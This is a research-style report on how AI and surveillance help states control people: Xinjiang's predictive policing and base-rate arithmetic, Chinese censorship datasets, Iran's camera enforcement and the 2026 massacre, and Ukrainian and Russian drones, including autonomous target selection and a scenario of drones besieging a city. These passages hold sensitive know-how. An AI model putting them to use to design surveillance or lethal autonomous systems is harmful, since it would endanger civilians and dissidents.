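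China's embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication". It said that Xinjiang had no detention camps, only vocational centres whose trainees could go home regularly, and that there had been no terrorist incident there for three years. Experts who examined the documents thought they were genuine, and the documents' rules about preventing escapes are hard to reconcile with the embassy's account. The claim about terrorism is harder to check because the government controls reporting from the region. It may be largely true, since a state that locks up one person in thirteen will probably catch some people who would have carried out attacks. But China, whose legal definition of terrorism is very broad, reported arresting just under 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019, about one for every 77 people in the camps.

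Even with the software, the government still had to hire many people. Between August 2016 and July 2017, according to the Jamestown Foundation, Xinjiang advertised 90,866 security jobs, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009. The Stasi had almost exactly that many full-time staff in 1989. Many of the jobs in Xinjiang were for assistant police with little training. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2020) found that well-paid posts with no educational requirements attracted many members of ethnic minorities, who ended up policing their own people. Xinjiang had also sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies on regular home visits since 2014.

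The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* cites a conservative estimate that by 2017 Xinjiang had 478 police officers per 100,000 people, compared with 212 nationally. The estimate excludes the paramilitary People's Armed Police. The platform created work for the police because someone had to follow up each alert in person.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian see the end of zero-COVID as a case of threshold whiplash. They trace it to what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma, in which a low threshold for suspicion flags many people who are not opponents, while a high one misses real opponents.

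The problem is worst when the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait being searched for, is very low. Their example is a population of one million that contains ten real threats. Suppose a test is right 99% of the time about both threats and innocent people. It will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. Only about one in every thousand people it flags is a real threat. If the police need three hours to check each person, they will spend about 30,000 hours finding ten.

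The share of flagged people who are innocent depends on the test's error rate as well as the base rate, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the test wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 100,000, it would flag ten innocent people along with the ten threats. A second 99% accurate test would also cut the 10,000 false positives to about 100, if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. In practice the mistakes would probably overlap, because any system that treats foreign calls as suspicious would be more likely to flag an innocent man with a foreign phone number in his records.

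Their other arguments hold up better. People change their behaviour once they know what the software looks for, and officials give it false data to please their superiors. The Xinjiang official's account supports the claim about false data. The police partly countered changes in behaviour by treating evasion itself as suspicious. The Aksu List, for example, includes people detained for repeatedly switching off their phones. This makes it harder to hide, but it also catches people whose batteries often run out.

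The government's targets seem to have been rare. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analysed leaked results from an app that the Urumqi police made residents install. Over nine months, the app searched 1.2 million phones nearly 11 million times. It compared a digital fingerprint of each file with the fingerprints of about 50,000 items that the police had listed as "violent and terrorist". About 1,400 phones, or one in 860, contained a match.

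Only 4% of those phones, about 56, contained files that Human Rights Watch could identify as calling for violence. That is one phone in 21,000, though the true number may be higher because many files could not be identified. Having such a file also doesn't make someone a terrorist.

The fingerprint method rarely makes technical mistakes, since two different files almost never share a fingerprint by accident. But 57% of the distinct files it matched were ordinary religious material, including readings from the Quran. A search could therefore be almost perfectly accurate by the police's definition and still flag people who had nothing to do with terrorism. Better AI would reduce the number of people flagged by mistake, but it wouldn't help those the police flagged because they considered Islam suspicious.

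### When the state does not mind detaining the innocent

The calibration dilemma restrains a government only if false positives cost it something. Suppose that a flagged person is a real threat with probability p, that leaving a real threat free would cost the government M, and that detaining an innocent person costs it D. Detaining everyone the software flags is worthwhile, from the government's point of view, when

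pM > (1 − p)D.

In the example with a million people, p is about one in a thousand. The government will therefore detain all 10,000 innocents if it thinks a missed threat is at least a thousand times as bad as a wrongful detention. A government that feared a bombing and cared little about Uyghurs could easily think so. Xinjiang's leaders seem to have thought so, because in the leaked documents they told officials to intern people if suspicion of terrorism could not be "ruled out".

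Anastasopoulos and Lian would answer that D includes the anger of the population and the time the police waste. Xinjiang had both, but the government could withstand them. Uyghurs are less than 1% of China's population, and most Chinese people knew no one in the camps. Frightened generals could overthrow a ruler in Capozza's model, but the detainees' relatives had no army and could not vote the government out.

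The uncertainty may even have helped the government. Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that state terror works partly because "you don't know when you're not OK". Many people who had left Xinjiang told Human Rights Watch that they avoided saying anything of substance to their families. By Kuran's reasoning, such caution would have left the government knowing less about what Uyghurs really thought. That lack of knowledge matters less to a government that detains people on slight suspicion than to one that tries to pick out its real opponents.

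China has not abruptly loosened its controls in Xinjiang as it did when it ended zero-COVID. Hundreds of thousands of people were still in prison five years after the mass detentions began, and Sania and colleagues list the platform among systems that are still expanding. According to Human Rights Watch, the company that built it won a contract worth nearly $43 million in 2020 for a similar platform in Yinchuan. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, where many of the Hui, another Muslim minority, live. The calibration dilemma therefore explains well why predictive policing harms so many innocent people, but it gives little reason to expect a determined government to abandon such policing.

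### Could a government do this to a whole nation?

Applying Xinjiang's methods to all 1.4 billion people in China would take an enormous number of enforcers. The table scales up the Xinjiang figures by population, using the region's whole population of about 25 million as the base for police, and its 13 million Turkic Muslims as the base for home visits and detention.

| | Xinjiang | Same rate across China |
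|---|---|---|
| Police officers | 120,000 | 6.7 million |
| Officials making home visits | 200,000 | 21.5 million |
| People in camps | 1 million | 108 million |

China has about 3 million police officers by the same measure, so it would need 3.7 million more. That would be expensive but possible. Holding 108 million people would be far harder, since the whole world has only about 11 million prisoners. Xinjiang could also draw money and officials from a country with more than fifty times its population, and China as a whole would have no such outside support.

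If each detainee had five close relatives, up to 46% of the population, including many of the police, would be in a camp or have a close relative in one. In Xinjiang the government also detained officials it considered disloyal, which was easier because it could replace them with people from outside the region.

But a ruler would not need to detain people at Xinjiang's rate. El Salvador's rate of 1.5% would mean 21 million prisoners in China, still about twice the world's total. Detaining one person in a thousand would mean 1.4 million prisoners, which might be enough to remove most of the likely organizers. The government would then have to choose its targets much more carefully than it did in Xinjiang, and the calibration dilemma would matter again, because each person detained by mistake would take a place needed for a real opponent.

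Restricting people's movements with checkpoint alarms is cheaper than holding them in camps, and might spread more easily. Some of the people the platform flagged were not sent to a camp but set off alarms when they passed through checkpoints. One man, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, set off an alarm at a shopping mall after his release from police detention. The officers who came for him advised him to stay away from public places. After another alarm, he spent weeks at home with no guard at his door. The health codes, which covered nearly the whole country, confined people in a similar way. But most people accepted the codes as protection against a virus, and might be less willing to stay at home because software had flagged them as disloyal.

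### Facial recognition and protest across China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether facial recognition helps local governments in the rest of China prevent protests. They combined records of almost 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 incidents of unrest from 2014 to 2020, which they took from a database of news reports.

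Local governments bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest in their area. That makes it difficult to measure whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most cameras also had the most protests. Beraja and his colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but which local officials can't control. Weather that favoured protest produced less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of the technology than it did elsewhere.

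The method is clever but indirect, and the economists say they cannot directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest. Areas that bought cameras may also have hired more police or trained them better. Censorship keeps many protests out of the news, so a fall in reported unrest might partly reflect better censorship. The White Paper protests of 2022, which came after the period they studied, took place in some of the most heavily watched cities in the world.

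The study found that companies that sold the software produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning a government contract than before, including products for private customers. Government spending on repression therefore funded some of the research that could make later repression easier.

These findings are compatible with Anastasopoulos and Lian, who accept that AI is good at confirming who someone is when the police already have his picture. A camera at a protest does this. The protesters have shown they are opponents by turning up, so the base rate of opponents in the crowd is close to 100%. Predicting which of a million people at home will join the next protest is much harder.

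### What language models add

The software in the Xinjiang app could compare numbers and match files, but it couldn't interpret a conversation, as language models can. There is evidence that Chinese censors and police have begun to use language models or want to.

In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples of Chinese text, meant to help a language model find sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police officers, political satire, and discussion of Taiwan. An older filter that searched for forbidden words would miss a joke or proverb that a language model might flag. The dataset was for "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to government censorship and propaganda. Nobody has established who made it or how well the model performed.

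In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned several accounts that appeared to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs. The Xinjiang platform already did something close to this. The request does not prove that anyone built the proposed system.

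The government also regulates the models. Since 2022, as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, large Chinese platforms have had to file details of any recommendation software that could influence public opinion, and update the filing when the software changes. Similar rules for generative AI add identity checks and human review of politically sensitive functions. The government requires human review partly because it does not trust the software to judge politics alone, and this limits how much labour the software can save.

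In Xinjiang, a language model could take over much of the questioning that exhausted the officials. It could phone every villager who had gone "off-grid", ask where he had been, check his answer against his phone records and write the report. The police would then receive fewer faked reports from tired officials who ticked the box for working in the fields, and some villagers whom those officials would have left alone would go to a camp.

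## Iran: camera enforcement and the January 2026 uprising

Since 2022 Iran's government has used cameras and text messages to try to make women cover their hair, mostly without success. In January 2026 it used rifles and machine guns against a nationwide uprising and stayed in power.

### Text messages instead of patrols

Iran has required women to cover their hair and neck since soon after the 1979 revolution. For years, patrols known as the morality police stopped women in the street and detained those whose clothes broke the rules. In September 2022 one of these women, 22-year-old Mahsa Amini, died in custody. Protests spread across the country under the slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom", and security forces killed as many as 551 people, according to a United Nations (UN) fact-finding mission.

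After that, any street arrest might have started another uprising. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras to identify women without headscarves. The method worked best on drivers. A camera or an officer recorded the car's number plate, and the registered owner received a warning by text message, even if someone else, such as the owner's daughter, had been driving. Owners who ignored the warnings could lose the car.

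The police also had a phone app called Nazer, which let approved members of the public report an uncovered woman in a vehicle by entering the plate, place and time. The UN mission said in 2025 that a report could trigger a text message to the vehicle's owner almost at once. By then the app also covered taxis, ambulances and public transport.

How much the police used facial recognition is less certain. Officials had talked about it since 2022, and the UN mission reported that a university in Tehran had installed it at an entrance gate. Some women said they had received penalties without meeting a police officer, but an informant or a number plate could also have identified them. Anastasopoulos and Lian call Iran's street cameras "AI-driven", although reading number plates requires only the kind of software used to collect road tolls.

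In June 2023 the police published figures for the first two months, which Amnesty International reported:

| Action | Number | Share of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings by text message | almost 1 million | |
| Orders to keep the car off the road for a time | 133,174 | 13% |
| People referred to the courts | more than 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Cars seized | 2,000 | 0.2% |

The police therefore seized about one car for every 500 warnings. Some drivers presumably covered their hair after the first message, so the low rate of seizures doesn't prove the warnings failed. The police also had a reason to make the scheme look busy. It is unclear how many women the state has punished in total, but some penalties were much harsher than losing a car. In January 2024, Roya Heshmati received 74 lashes.

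Anastasopoulos and Lian call such surveillance a "panopticon bluff". The panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a single guard could watch any inmate at any moment, so all of them would behave in case he was looking. People may likewise obey cameras that nobody is monitoring. But the bluff stops working once people see the system fail, and Anastasopoulos and Lian give Tehran as an example. A woman who has received three text messages and still has her car knows that the threat is weaker than it sounded.

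Hardliners in parliament wanted heavier penalties. Their "hijab and chastity" law, which completed its passage in September 2024, provided for large fines, travel bans and long prison terms, and required the police to use AI to identify offenders. It would have made punishment much more automatic. The law was due to take effect that December, but the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates Iran's security policy, put it on hold because the country's leaders feared the reaction. President Masoud Pezeshkian had said the law was unclear and might do a lot of damage in society.

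### The uprising of January 2026

The uprising began as an economic protest on 28 December 2025, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops with the currency at a record low. Protesters went on to demand political change, and the movement reached all 31 provinces and more than 200 cities (Ali, 2026, *Iranian regime killed 221 children during January 2026 protests*). Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since 1979.

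On 8 January the government shut down the internet and mobile phone networks. *Unreported Atrocities* (2026), a Center for Human Rights in Iran report based on interviews with eyewitnesses in smaller cities, says that orders to shoot to kill went out between eight and nine that evening. The witnesses described heavy machine guns and snipers with laser sights, and said that security forces shot people who were helping the wounded.

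The UN mission published its findings in September. According to The National's *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026), security forces fired assault rifles into crowds from rooftops, and in Karaj, near Tehran, they used tear gas to trap demonstrators in narrow alleys and then opened fire. More than 700 people with eye injuries came to one Tehran hospital between 8 and 10 January.

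The government then pursued the survivors. ABC News' *1 month after Iran regime's deadliest crackdown, the death toll mounts* reports that security forces watched the hospitals for wounded protesters, so many of the injured treated themselves at home with advice from doctors on social media. By then, the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA) had counted more than 51,500 arrests and at least 331 broadcasts of forced confessions. Between March and August, the state executed at least 29 men in connection with the protests, five of them in public.

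The UN mission found that the communications shutdown lasted more than five months, which would make it the longest nationwide shutdown on record. Ali writes that it lasted for weeks. The accounts may differ because some services came back before others.

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the government has been at war for much of the time since. The official story of the January killings was that soldiers had died as martyrs fighting foreign-backed terrorist cells. By July, Alhurra, an Arabic-language news outlet, was reporting that this story could not be challenged inside Iran. More than 70 people were still at risk of execution in September.

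### How many people died

On 21 January, Iran's Interior Ministry and a state foundation for the families of the war dead put the death toll at 3,117, according to Okezone's *Iran Rilis Jumlah Resmi Korban Jiwa Protes Massal, 3.117 Orang Dinyatakan Tewas* (2026). The government described 2,427 of the dead as civilians and members of the security forces, and the other 690 as "terrorists". This breakdown is hard to trust because officials forced some families to sign statements that their dead relatives had worked for the state. The Greek news site Liberal.gr gives the count from Iran Human Rights, a Norway-based group whose data the UN cites.

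| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government, January | 3,117 | Official count |
| Iran Human Rights, January | at least 3,428, possibly over 20,000 | A minimum count and an upper estimate |
| HRANA, 22 January | at least 4,902 | Activists in Iran confirm each death |
| HRANA, 27 January | at least 6,126 | Same method |
| Center for Human Rights in Iran, 30 January | 6,479 confirmed, 17,091 under review | Limited reports, mostly from major cities |
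| Anastasopoulos and Lian, April | "may have exceeded" 30,000 | No count given |

The Jerusalem Post's *Iranians testify about regime murders of loved ones in Jan. massacres* cites estimates of 35,000 to 40,000, the highest of all.

HRANA's figure is the most useful minimum. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) notes that the group's counts were accurate in earlier rounds of unrest. If every death under review on 30 January had proved real, the total would have been about 23,600. But about ten days later HRANA had 11,000 deaths under review and had confirmed hardly any more, so some of the earlier cases may have been duplicates. On the other hand, little evidence came from small towns, where few people had the satellite connections that got around the shutdown.

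The UN mission interviewed 73 people and examined videos, satellite images and medical records, but could not establish a total. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN: Iranian Authorities Committed Crimes Against Humanity* (2026) quotes the mission's view that there are "strong grounds to believe" the true figures are significantly higher than the official ones. Even the government's number is more than five times the toll of the 2022 protests.

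### Did force or technology save the government?

The Center for Human Rights in Iran says the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and the Basij, a volunteer militia under the Corps' command, were mainly responsible for the killings of 8 and 9 January. Iran's new rulers set up the Corps in 1979 as a military force alongside the regular army they had inherited. Anastasopoulos and Lian say foreign Shia militias also took part in the killings.

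Some soldiers or policemen may have refused to shoot, though a communications shutdown would have made this hard to confirm. Any units that refused were too few to prevent large-scale killings, which the UN mission found in every province. The Guards had strong reasons to obey. They own large businesses, and a new government would probably take their money and put many of them on trial. In Dragu and Gieczewski's model, enforcers work hardest to save a regime when they would lose almost everything if it fell, as the Guards would.

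Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, not technological control. The order of events supports their conclusion, since cameras had not kept people at home and the protests kept spreading until the security forces opened fire.

The shutdown was also technology, though, and it probably helped the government a great deal. It kept protesters in one city from learning how many people were out in the next, and by Kuran's reasoning people decide whether to join partly by how many others are protesting. It also slowed the news of the killings. None of this required AI. Cutting off phones and messages would have deprived surveillance software of much of its data, so the government gave up some of its ability to detect opponents to make it harder for them to organize.

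Cameras may have been more useful afterwards, when the police were looking for people who had gone home. Witnesses described house-to-house raids at night and arrests in hospitals, which would not require cameras. But it is unknown how many of the 51,500 arrests began with a recorded face or number plate.

### Headscarves after the shooting

The government killed thousands of people in January, but by the summer it was not making most women in central Tehran cover their hair. *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* (Najibullah and Kaviani, 2026) found that the patrols had largely vanished by June, although the law had not changed. *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (AP, 2026) reports that the authorities enforced the rules at first, then eased them to keep the peace. *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (Karimi and Lister, 2026) reports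 that the leadership disagreed about whether and how to enforce the rules.

By November some women in Tehran were wearing short skirts and sleeveless tops. Exame's *A revolução silenciosa nas ruas de Teerã* (2026) describes a shopkeeper who sells such clothes but displays long, traditional ones in her window. A jeweller said she usually went without a headscarf but quickly put one on in official buildings and heavily patrolled areas. Most of these reports come from Tehran and none measures compliance, which may be much higher in small towns.

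Some enforcement has moved indoors. Fakti.bg's *How the Tehran regime plans to force women to cover their heads* mentions women who said that banks and clinics had turned them away for not wearing a headscarf. This turns bank clerks and receptionists into enforcers, though many may not want the job. AFP reports that in late October Tehran's chief prosecutor warned government managers against "negligence" and said that 28 agencies had legal duties under the dress code. His warning suggests that some officials were not carrying out the rules. In November the authorities arrested several people in central Tehran for promoting the removal of the hijab.

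A government could crush an uprising with a few days of shooting and still not enforce a dress code, because a dress code has to be enforced every day. Suppose five million women go out uncovered each day, and two officers need half an hour to stop each woman and record her case. Stopping them all would take five million officer-hours a day, or 625,000 officers working eight-hour shifts.

The government wouldn't have to stop them all. If it stopped one in a hundred, a woman who went out every day could expect to be stopped three or four times a year. That would take only 6,250 officers, which Iran could easily find. But those officers would have 50,000 confrontations a day, and the 2022 uprising began with one. The jeweller thought the authorities were allowing a little more freedom to keep people calm.

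### The last-mile problem

Lian (2026), one of the two critics of Iran's cameras, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, but that "seeing is not enforcing". Autocrats still need people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. The title compares the gap between detecting a breach and punishing it to the "last mile" of a delivery, the final stretch to the customer's door.

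The problem can be put as a simple formula. Suppose that the state detects a breach with probability d, that its enforcers act on what they detect with probability e, and that the penalty does harm F to the offender. The penalty he should expect is then

d × e × F.

If patrols detect 10% of breaches and act on half of those, the expected penalty is 5% of F. If cameras detect 90% and the police act on 1% of those, the expected penalty falls to 0.9% of F, even though detection has risen ninefold.

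Iran fits this argument only in part. On the dress code, e was low partly because some officials neglected their duties, but also because the leaders held back from punishing people, which doesn't indicate a problem with their enforcers. In January 2026, when the leaders gave a far more terrible order, enough of their men carried it out.

AI might also make officials more obedient. The essay *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared data from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and favouring relatives. Local governments began to abandon the system in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Another article, published alongside Lian's in the Journal of Democracy (2026), predicts that such monitoring will have more success and that autocrats will use AI to root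 out officials who delay, leak or refuse to cooperate.

A computer can also enforce a simple penalty, such as taking a fine from a bank account, without a police officer deciding whether to act. Fines therefore depend less on officials than arrests do. Iran's suspended law would have moved towards this kind of automatic enforcement.

### When soldiers change sides

Research on uprisings pays close attention to whether soldiers and police defect. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, drive out an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attracted more people from more parts of society, so soldiers and police were more likely to have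 friends or relatives in the crowd. Campaigns were much more likely to win when members of the security forces changed sides.

Iran's revolution was one of their cases. On 11 February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the shah's last government fell the same day. The men who took power had seen how an unreliable army could help bring down a ruler, which is one reason they built the Revolutionary Guards.

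These figures may exaggerate the effect of defection. Soldiers often change sides because they think the movement is about to win, as Singh found with coups, so some defections result from success rather than cause it. The data also include only campaigns with at least 1,000 participants, so they leave out a police state that arrests the first fifty organizers, which may be the best example of effective control.

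Uprisings have since become less successful. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth found that the success rate of nonviolent revolutions peaked at 65% in the 1990s and had been below 34% since 2010. Average participation at the peak of a campaign had fallen from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%, and movements relied more on street protests than on strikes, which are harder to suppress by shooting people. More recently, Chenoweth has attributed the decline at least partly to technology, arguing that autocratic governments have kept most of the benefits of new tools for themselves while democracy movements have been slow to adopt AI. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the decline itself, which began well before today's AI.

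Chenoweth also observed that hardly any campaign has failed after 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In Iran that would be about 3.2 million people. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that "millions" took to the streets in January, so Iran may be an exception, but crowd estimates during a communications shutdown are unreliable.

Bahrain was an exception in 2011. Its rulers brought in troops from Saudi Arabia, and according to *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen*, they staff their police mostly with Pakistanis and bar Shia citizens, the majority of the population, from the security forces. Foreigners are less likely to defect because they usually have no relatives among the protesters. Rulers have relied on foreign forces for this reason for centuries, and Iran's use of foreign militias, if Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about it, is a recent example.

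### What machines would have to do

Armed machines would also have no family ties to the protesters. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, lists automated violence as one way AI could help regimes suppress dissent. If a ruler had enough machines that would obey only him, the research on defection would be of little use in judging his chances.

To replace the Guards and the Basij, such machines would have to do what those forces did in January, when they held streets in more than 200 cities, searched houses, dragged people out of hospitals and guarded tens of thousands of prisoners. No government is known to have a machine that can arrest a person who struggles, let alone a force of them that can control a city for weeks without soldiers nearby. The machines would also have to distinguish protesters from bystanders and plain-clothes government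 agents, and keep working while people threw blankets and paint over their cameras.

A massacre would require much less of them. The security forces killed many bystanders in January, and a government that accepts such deaths does not need weapons that choose their targets carefully. A drone that fires at anything that moves would be enough to clear a closed street. The check that soldiers provide is therefore weakest against massacres, where it matters most, because killing a crowd is easier to automate than governing the survivors.

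Even then, the ruler would depend on the engineers who maintain the machines. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* calls them the "new digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. They could delay an alert or degrade a camera feed at a critical moment, and the ruler might not understand their work well enough to notice.

Suppose that a system has 20 engineers, any one of whom could disable it, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so during an uprising. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them does is

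0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

If 5% of an army of 100,000 refuse to fight, 95,000 soldiers remain. That overstates the army's reliability, because refusals spread among soldiers who are watching one another. A careful ruler would make sure that no single engineer could shut everything down. He would also find it much easier to pay 20 engineers well and keep them under guard than to do the same for 100,000 soldiers, but he would have to trust somebody to check the engineers' work.

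Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from abroad, which would give foreign companies and their governments power over them. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched both models off for everyone until the end of the month. Iran, which is under American sanctions, could not legally rent such models. It would have to rely on its own engineers, models that anyone can download, or a supplier such as China.

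## Controlling a rival state: drones in Ukraine, occupation in Iraq

A government that wants to control a rival state starts without the police, courts and informants that Iran's rulers already had in every city when the uprising of January 2026 began. That government has to defeat the other country's army or frighten its leaders into giving in, and then find people who will run the country for it. Russia has been trying to subdue Ukraine since February 2022, in a war that both sides now fight largely with drones. The United States overthrew Iraq's government in three weeks in 2003, then spent more than eight years trying to control the country.

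### Millions of cheap drones

The most common drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot watches video from the camera and flies the drone into the target. Choussat (2026), who researches military technology at the Center for AI Safety, puts the price at about $500.

Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council said in January that more than 160 companies could make over 8 million FPV drones a year, according to *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026). Actual output may be lower. Charter 97's *Украина задействует на передовой в два раза больше FPV-дронов, чем Россия* (2026) reports that the plan for 2026 is 7 million drones of all types, of which over 65%, or more than 4.5 million, are FPVs. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), the soldier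 and former member of parliament Yegor Firsov expects 8 to 9 million FPVs alone. Production is growing quickly. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that by October the army had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025.

Russia makes a similar number. Világgazdaság's *Rémületes hírt közölt Oroszország* (2026) quotes Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister, as saying Russian manufacturers can produce over 15,000 FPV drones a day, or about 5.5 million a year. At $500 each, a year's production would cost about $2.75 billion, roughly a fifth of the price of a new American aircraft carrier.

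*Russia's War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing* (Shekhovtsov) attributes 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides to drones. The Ukrainian security council attributes about 60% of Russian losses to first-person-view (FPV) drones alone. The Ukrainian defence ministry's higher figure of 90%, cited in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026), is drones' share of all Russian targets hit, including vehicles and equipment.

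The ministry also claims that drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers between January and mid-July 2026. It signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of the year, or about $39,000 per casualty. This is only a rough estimate, because the contracts also covered drones that hit other targets or had not yet arrived.

Ukraine stops most of the long-range drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. These include Iranian-designed Shaheds and unarmed decoys. According to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Ukraine destroyed 4,859 of 6,473 Shaheds that month, or 75%. It stopped 89% of the conventional Shaheds but only 66% of the faster jet-powered ones, so a jet-powered one was about three times as likely to get through. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* reports a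 higher rate, 83%, for the last week of November, when Russia launched about 273 drones a day. About 46 a day still got through. All these figures come from Ukraine's General Staff.

Nobody publishes a similar rate for the front line. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) reports that Ukraine also stopped more than 43,000 short-range drones that month. If Manturov's figure is right, that is less than a tenth of what Russian factories could have made in October. Choussat says, without giving a source, that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets.

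### What pilots still do

A human pilot still flies most FPV drones. Former drone operator Dmytro Zhluktenko told Business Insider that Russian jamming often breaks the radio link just before impact, so many Ukrainian drones can lock on to a target. The pilot marks the target on his screen, and software steers the drone the rest of the way if he loses contact. McAuliffe's *Lethal algorithms* describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025.

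Some drones also choose their own targets. Ukrainian analysts found that late-2025 versions of Russia's V2U drone had no equipment for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have directed them after launch. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had picked the general area, and its software had picked the exact point to hit. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his country had used a drone in Crimea that selected targets without a pilot, but it was not in mass production. McAuliffe notes that there are no reliable numbers, but reports suggest that AI-guided drones are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

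Humans remain in charge mainly because the software makes mistakes about whom to attack. Choussat says only people can tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes a specialist warning that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own could go wrong and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

Drone warfare still takes many people. Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów* (2026) reports that Russia's drone force had about 101,000 members in spring 2026, more than the Stasi's full-time staff, and planned to reach 165,500 by the end of the year. Ukraine hopes that better software will let one operator control several drones. That would require fewer pilots, but not fewer people to build, carry and repair the drones.

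### What drones have achieved

Drones have made it extremely dangerous to gather troops near the front. In good weather, reconnaissance drones quickly find any concentration of soldiers within 40 kilometres of it, according to Charter 97's summary of an article in The Times. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, says armoured vehicles are destroyed long before they arrive, so both armies have to advance on foot. Firsov says Russian assault groups, which once numbered dozens of men, now often have only a few. Shekhovtsov thinks this makes a strategic breakthrough almost impossible for either side.

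Choussat points out that Russia has lost a third of its fleet, which can only mean its Black Sea Fleet, to a country without a navy. Missiles sank some of those ships, including the flagship *Moskva* in 2022, but Ukrainian drone boats sank several others. Russia moved most of its remaining warships away from their main base in Crimea, and that helped Ukraine resume exporting grain by sea.

Keeping an enemy out of an area is much easier than taking and governing it. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time in the war. The Russians there surrendered. This was an advance, but capturing one position is far less than controlling a city with hundreds of thousands of residents. Russia uses soldiers, police and officials to govern the parts of Ukraine it occupies. It has pressed people there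 to take Russian passports by making it hard to get medical care or keep a home without one.

In Kherson, Russia's military has tried to terrorize the population with drones alone. Russian troops withdrew from the city across the Dnipro river in November 2022. From 2024, Russian pilots on the opposite bank used small drones to attack people in the streets, in cars and in ambulances. A United Nations commission concluded in 2025 that the attacks were crimes against humanity and had driven thousands of people out. The drones had made parts of the city almost uninhabitable but gave Russia no authority over it, and those who stayed were still living under Ukrainian law.

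### Could autonomous drones besiege a city?

Choussat thinks autonomous drones could do far worse to a whole city. A drone that is allowed to kill anyone has a much easier task than one that must distinguish soldiers from civilians, so it could fly without a pilot long before software can replace pilots at the front. Without a pilot, there would be no radio link for defenders to jam. If large numbers of drones remained in the city after the first attack, survivors could not safely leave home for food or medical care, and relief workers could not reach them. Choussat expects more people to die afterward than in the first attack.

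Nets, guns and energy weapons can protect particular buildings from drones, but they are hard to extend across a whole city, and the attacker can study them beforehand. Choussat thinks such drones would appeal most to weak states, which could use them to threaten a superpower without building nuclear weapons. The United States and China would gain less because they already have other ways to deter an attack.

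Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, considered an even larger disaster in about 2018. He took the common objections to the idea that drone swarms could cause a global catastrophe and turned each into a condition that would have to be met:

- Drones would have to cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They would need to travel very long distances or have something to carry them.
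- They would have to get past defences and outnumber the people they were meant to kill.
- An arms race or a world war would have to lead states to build huge swarms, which someone would then have to turn on civilians, whether deliberately, by mistake or by hacking.
- Superintelligent AI would have to arrive at least several years later than small, cheap AI that could pilot a drone, since otherwise it would come before anyone could build the swarms.

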